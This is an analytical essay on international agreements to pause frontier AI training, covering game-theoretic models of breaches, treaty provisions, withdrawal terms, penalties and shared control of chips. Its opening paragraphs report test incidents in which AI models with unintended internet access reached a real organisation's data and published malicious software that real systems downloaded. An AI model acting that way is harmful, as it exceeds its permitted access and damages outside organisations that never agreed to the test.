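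On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents, the earliest from April, involving two named Claude models and an internal research model. Internet access had mistakenly been left open in an outside company's test environment. In one case a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real organisation's data, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything. All three incidents happened in testing, so they are weaker evidence about the dangers of training itself.

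Both companies then paused some of their training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

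Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It said most of this training had resumed, but some tasks still needed manual review or better monitoring. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) concluded that both companies had largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, and that neither had adopted a formal pause.

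The pauses gave the companies time to improve security but did not undo earlier training. Both companies still had their weights, methods and staff, so they could restart within weeks. OpenAI has reported encrypting the model behind the Hugging Face breach and barring researchers from using it, but has not reported deleting it. Keeping it made sense because investigators needed to study what had gone wrong. A government could find equally good reasons to keep a model it had promised to delete.

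### Which early steps could honestly be called reversible

The most honest offer a dissenting member could make would be to undo its preparations. If it had only gathered chips at a declared site, it could switch them off and invite its partners to inspect the site.

An unapproved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or one 10% over the main limit, could also qualify if the member used only known methods and shared custody of the weights with its partners from the start. Without joint custody, the member could honestly promise to stop training but could not prove that the weights were gone. Even with joint custody, it could not promise to undo any harm the model had done to outside systems during the run.

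Further training of an already strong model would be harder to undo, because a single hidden copy would preserve the whole gain. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP carries the same risk on a larger scale.

Reopening research on training methods is the hardest step to undo, even if it looks mild. A member that wanted its partners to believe its offer to reverse its steps would have to leave that research paused and begin with a small training run that used known methods at a site they could already inspect.

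## How the other members would answer

Suppose a dissenting member announces a training run 10% above the limit, at a site its partners can inspect, and offers to go no further if they agree to raise the limit. The partners could reply in five main ways. No government has faced this choice, so the analysis below relies on draft agreements, one formal model and reasoning from both.

| Reply | What happens to the pause | Main danger |
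|---|---|---|
| Agree to a higher limit | It continues at a higher level | The same member, or another, tries again |
| Wait | The limit binds everyone except one member | The partners run out of time to respond |
| Match the run | Every member trains at a new level that nobody negotiated | Each run invites a larger one |
| Withdraw shared benefits | It continues, and the member pays for its breach | The member has less reason to stay |
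| Use force | It survives only if the attack works and the conflict stays small | War between nuclear powers |

Conceding and matching both raise the limit in practice. If the other members concede, they can at least negotiate where the new limit lies and who inspects it. Matching worked tolerably when the United States responded to Russia's suspension of New START, because each side only withheld information and both kept to the warhead limit. If the other members matched a training run, every side would have a more capable model, and they would be exceeding the limit too, as the dissenting member wanted.

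Withdrawing a member's benefits would put pressure on it only slowly. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the main benefit of membership is access to AI chips, which only members may buy and use, under inspection. Chips last only a few years, so a member without its own chip factories would eventually run short, but it could first finish many training runs on the chips it already had.

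Force raises different problems for open and secret projects. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that governments would struggle to deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, because they could not reliably see what their rivals were doing. If a member announced its step, its partners would know about it, but they could still disagree about how dangerous the training run was.

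### Gan's model of a pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models mathematically how a country would respond if its partner secretly broke a pause. One country leads the other by six months. Both have stopped improving their AI systems but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume improving them. If the other finds out in time, it chooses between restarting its own programme and continuing to wait.

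The payoffs combine the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control (4), the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the cost of each policy. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not answer | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
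| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Gan also chose the risks and costs as examples.

Once a country discovers a breach, it does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). Restarting recovers half of the strategic control, worth 60% × 2 = 1.2, but it adds 0.6 in development costs and loses another 0.2 by increasing the risk to survival. The threat to restart is therefore believable, and it is what discourages cheating.

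How much monitoring the countries need depends on the response window, the time a country has to act before it can no longer answer the other's advance. Let w be that window in months, and m the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat gets 1.0 if its partner finds out in time and 3.2 otherwise, so complying is at least as good when

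m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating no better than complying, although 68% of attempts would still succeed.

Gan measures the window as the time the trailing country would need to catch up with a paused leader. That is 12 months if the country starts when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts two years later. The capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Their compute doubles every six months, a sixteenfold increase over two years, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster.

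A shorter window requires more monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, and monitoring at level m costs it 27m, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The required monitoring reaches that limit at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the countries can still deter cheating, but monitoring costs them more than they gain from pausing. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while a two-month delay in restarting brings it forward to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let each other check it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and the date moves to month 25.5.

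Countries that are more evenly matched have less time before the one behind catches up. If that country has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, those two countries could not sustain any pause.

Two of Gan's own findings weaken the threat to restart. In one version, Gan replaces the payoff table's milder risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than restart, so its threat isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Gan also notes that a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first. The model therefore applies only where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example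 because a government could use it before the race ends.

### From secret advances to open steps

Gan models only secret advances. The extension to open steps here is not Gan's, and the numbers it adds are invented.

A member's partners would learn of an announced step without monitoring, and they could restart training at once. A member with Gan's payoffs would then get 1.0 instead of 2.5, so it would never announce a step if it expected them to restart.

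But partners would probably not restart over one small run. In Gan's model, a country that starts advancing cannot stop until the end, so the other side loses a lot by waiting. A dissenting member, however, can stop after every run. Its partners keep most of the benefit of the pause while they wait, and they can still restart later. If they restarted immediately, they would give up 1.5 to punish a run that had barely harmed them. The member can work this out too, so it might advance far through a series of small steps.

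The response window is the time the partners have to decide, since they can wait only while a later restart would still come soon enough. At the start of Gan's pause they have 12 months, enough for a member to take five steps sixty days apart, as Iran did. At month 24 they have 5.74 months, a little less than three such intervals. Between countries with equal compute, the window at month 24 is 1.22 months, or about 37 days. These figures assume that the member trains at full speed throughout, so a real series of steps would leave somewhat more time. Even so, a run that partners would tolerate early in a pause might make them restart at once if it came two years later.

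The estimate is less useful if the dissenting member is already ahead, because its partners cannot work out how much time they have from how long it needs to overtake them. In the main example, Gan simply assumes they have 12 months.

### When the breach is part of the prize

Iran breached its limits to win economic relief, whereas a dissenting member would get some of what it wants from each training run itself. If the other members respond by restarting their own training, they may therefore fail to deter it, because they would be abandoning the limit it objects to.

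Gan's assumptions rule out a country that prefers a race to a pause. In the model, a race is always more dangerous and more expensive, and gives each country the same share of control as the pause did. A real government might still prefer a race. Suppose it thinks a race would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 15%, and puts the growth it loses by pausing at 1.2. By Gan's formulas, the pause is then worth 1.5 to it and a race 1.75.

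The partners may have a third option, which is to raise the limit for everyone and share inspections. The table adds this option, with invented values, and a second kind of dissenting member, one that wants a higher limit but fears a race as much as its partners do.

| | Pause | Higher shared limit | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partners | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Member that prefers a race to the pause | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.75 |
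| Member that fears a race | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

If a member prefers a race, its partners get 1.8 by conceding and 1.0 by refusing, so they do better to concede. The tactic is stronger here than it was for Iran. The member gains something from every training run even if nobody concedes, so it can keep going for a long time, and its partners' most obvious threat does not deter it.

A member that fears a race is bluffing, and should stop once its partners look ready to restart. The difficulty for the partners is that they don't know which kind of member they face. If they refuse any concession, the bluffing member backs down and they keep 2.5, but the other kind races and they get 1.0. Refusing is the better choice only if they put the chance of facing a member that prefers a race below

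(2.5 − 1.8) / (2.5 − 1.0) ≈ 47%

Each training run that a member completes should make the others think it less likely that the member fears a race, because a member that did would be less likely to continue. Continuing to train therefore makes a concession more likely, as long as the others still believe that the member would respect the new limit.

That belief is harder to sustain when the government wants what it gains from the breach itself. Iran could plausibly say that it did not want to keep enriching once it could sell its oil. A government that openly wants more capable AI will find it harder to explain why it would stop at twice the old limit. If the partners expect it to break the new limit too, a concession only postpones the race, and they may prefer to start racing before they fall behind.

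Two governments could end up in a race even if both fear one. Suppose the member takes a step, expecting a higher shared limit, but its partners think it wants to race and restart training. The member could stop, but its payoff would be 0.6 if it waited alone and 1.0 if it raced, so it continues. Each side then gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it could have had. Gan finds that racing remains a stable outcome even where both countries would gain from a pause, because each races if it expects the other to. An open step could create that expectation, and so could the partners' preparations, since preparing to restart looks much like having decided to.

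The size of the demand also matters. If the member insists on ending the pause, the middle column of the table no longer applies. The partners then get much the same race whether they concede or restart, so they have little reason to reward the breach. A dissenting member has a better chance if it asks for a specific higher limit that its partners could accept.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

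Forethought argues that a pause can make its own collapse more dangerous. Under Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, it could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times faster. It would therefore run about 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in the first case and as little as a day in the second.

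Unused methods would accumulate too, because companies would publish their research and the governments would then ban the methods they thought too dangerous. A member that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once.

This makes a restart a worse reply to noncompliance the longer a pause lasts. The other members would know that restarting their own training might set off something nobody could control, so they would hesitate to threaten it. A government that did not believe in the danger would hesitate less. Bargaining power would therefore shift towards the members least worried about a collapse, which is undesirable in an agreement meant to prevent one.

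Forethought admits that the argument depends on how dangerous an intelligence explosion would have been anyway. If it would almost certainly kill everyone at its original speed, a faster one is hardly worse. More chips may also make AI safer by letting developers get high performance from large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of chips first and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The weakness is that improved methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Plan A relies instead on the threat of mutual compute destruction. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says the plan also rejects a complete shutdown, on the view that it would be unstable over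 time and that people would need to keep seeing some progress and benefits.

A cap on chip production would be a milder remedy. Under Article VI of the draft treaty, the Executive Council could limit annual production to replacements and modest growth, so that no member could stockpile chips and race soon after leaving. Members would give up the permitted uses that the additional chips could have served. The growth rate of compute is one of the two inputs that matter most in Gan's model. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date for a workable pause would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Members would do best to agree on a cap when they sign, because the council acts by consensus and any member on it could later block one.

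### The dispute clock

Under Article XI of the draft, any member may raise a concern about another. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Chemical Weapons Convention members have ten days to explain themselves. Scher and colleagues say even five may prove too long. Under the nuclear deal, Iran's partners had at least 35 days before a complaining government could stop performing its commitments.

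These deadlines suit a suspected secret breach better than an announced one. If a member has already said what it will train, where and why, its partners need a decision rather than clarification, and the article sets no deadline for a decision. A member could finish a training run at the limit in about three days, while its partners were still waiting for the explanation.

The voting rule is a more serious weakness. Because the council decides by consensus, either of its first two members, the United States and China, could block a finding against itself, and these are the two governments most able to carry out a series of steps. Excluding the accused government from the vote would remove its veto, but with only two members, its main rival would be the sole judge. A larger council, or a neutral panel for disputes, would be fairer. Friedman includes third-party dispute resolution among the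 features of a more credible agreement. Both powers would probably resist letting outsiders settle disputes.

A better rule for open steps would start the partners' response period at the announcement. The member would have to give, say, thirty days' notice of any run above the limit, and its partners would have to answer before the run began. That would give them time without requiring them to approve anything. A member willing to break the main limit might ignore the notice rule as well, but one that wants to bargain has good reason to obey it, and partners would learn something from a member that did not.

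### Protective actions

Article XII would allow members to use sabotage, seizure or military attack to prevent the creation of superintelligence. Such actions must be necessary and proportionate, and governments should try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. The attacker would publicly state its target, its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a measured attack.

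The article is both too strong and too vague to handle a small, open step. The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so even a 10% breach could lead to the use of force. Proportionality would weigh against force, because such a run would probably produce a weak model. The other members could reasonably disagree about which rule should prevail, and the dissenting member might wrongly guess which one they would follow.

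Scher and colleagues defend the explicit wording by arguing that deterrence works better when everyone understands the consequences. That argument is fair for a very large run but much less persuasive for a small one on the territory of a nuclear power, which may not believe the threat. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could encourage a government to strike first, or to destroy the other side's data centres during a false alarm. A clearer article would name a size of run below which members could not use force, though a dissenting member would then know exactly how large a run it could train without risking force.

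### Notice periods and the price of leaving

Under Article XV, a government may leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of AI chips above the small size that needs no inspection. Even after leaving, it would remain exposed to protective actions.

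Scher and colleagues want to stop governments from leaving the agreement in order to race, and these terms would discourage that. But they also make staying and breaking the rules look less risky by comparison. A government that leaves is certain to lose its chips, while one that stays and commits a small violation faces penalties that its partners have yet to agree on and that it might be able to veto. Articles XI to XV offer no lawful way to suspend one limit while keeping the others, so a dissenting member would have a strong reason to choose graduated noncompliance.

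Finke recommends four months' notice to withdraw. This would let a member respond if an outside country acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training in time. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier survey, 72% had notice periods at least about that long. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

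Gan's figures support the shorter period, if applied to an outside rival that behaves like the country behind in the model. Two years into a pause, such a rival would need 5.74 months to catch up, so a member bound to 12 months' notice would be too late. Against a rival with equal compute, even four months would be too long within the first year. But a shorter notice period would give the partners less time to prepare for a member's departure.

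However long the notice period is, it should restart in full if a government renews its notice of withdrawal. Otherwise, a government could revive an old withdrawal with one day left, as North Korea claimed to do in 2003.

### Partial suspension by agreement

Members could also agree in advance on a limited right to break the rules. In a hypothetical version, a member that had lost a vote on raising the limit could carry out one training run a year at up to twice the limit. It would have to give sixty days' notice, use only approved methods, admit inspectors and share custody of the weights. Every other member would then have the same right. Members would follow an agreed procedure instead of confronting each other, and inspectors would stay at the site.

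Critics could reply that every member would use the allowance, so the real limit would be double the written one. Negotiators could account for that by setting the written limit lower. A harder objection is that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so even a small allowance might go too far. The members would also legalise the practice runs that make a later, larger breach easier.

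The argument for such a clause is that a dissenting member might carry out these training runs anyway. The clause would be most useful in an agreement whose members already disagreed about how long the pause should last. If all the members feared the next run equally, the clause would create a risk for no good reason.

### Scheduled votes

A scheduled vote could give a dissenting member a reason to wait. Under the draft treaty, members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could change the terms, by consensus. A dissenting member could do little at the conference beyond stating its objections, whereas under the five-year term that Finke recommends, the pause could lapse without the other members' consent.

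Finke recognises the drawbacks of a fixed date. Companies that expected the pause to end would use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid restart, and lobbyists would know when to concentrate their efforts. A dissenting member might also time its steps for the months before a vote, to show its partners what would happen if they extended the pause.

A fixed end date does protect the partners in one way, because once the remaining pause is shorter than the time a cheat needs to catch up, the leader restarts before the cheat can overtake it. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, this protection begins after month 31.8. But the same example suggests that five years is a long time to wait for the first vote, since the countries stop finding the pause worth its monitoring costs after month 18.9. Members could instead vote every year and raise the limit in small amounts, as Finke also envisages,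 though they would then argue about the limit more often, over smaller increases.

### Graded penalties

Article XI lists several penalties, including extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and sanctions, but does not say which penalty fits which breach. The other members would have to settle that during a crisis, and a member taking small steps would benefit from their disagreement.

The World Trade Organization has a more exact system. If a government loses a dispute and does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value, and arbitrators can rule on the amount. Members of a pause agreement could similarly fix a scale of penalties in advance. For example, inspectors might respond to an unapproved run below the limit by switching off the chips involved for a month, and to a run above it by switching off ten times as many for six months. These figures are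 invented, but whatever the scale, the penalty should outweigh what the member gained from the run.

Trade losses can be measured in money, but nobody can say precisely how much harm a training run does. A fixed scale of penalties based on compute would therefore punish some harmless runs too severely and some dangerous ones too lightly. A rich government might also decide to accept the penalty and breach the pause anyway. The scale would still let partners respond to a small breach without ignoring it or restarting training, provided the penalty took effect automatically and did not need the accused member's vote.

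### Shared control of chips

An automatic penalty needs some way to switch off the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest several options, similar to those in Plan A, that they left out of their main draft: switches that permanently shut down another country's clusters, chips with locks that need licences renewed by several governments, and data centres in third countries.

Renewable licences are better than permanent switches for responding to small steps, because a government could refuse to renew the licences at one site for a week. The member taking the steps would lose the use of that site and could regain it by stopping. If the locks were reliable, the member could not take a step without its partners' permission, so the tactic would lose most of its leverage.

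The same power would let governments pressure each other over trade, Taiwan or anything else. A government that would need its rival's permission to run hospitals or banks with AI might reasonably refuse to join. Licences that several governments could renew by majority vote would reduce this danger, but they would make it harder for any one government to stop a training run it feared.

Locks could also stop a country from responding to a breach. In Gan's model, countries comply because each can restart training if the other cheats. If one country had secretly disabled the locks on its own chips, it could train freely and refuse to renew its partner's licences. The partner could not restart, and would be worse off than if neither side had fitted locks.
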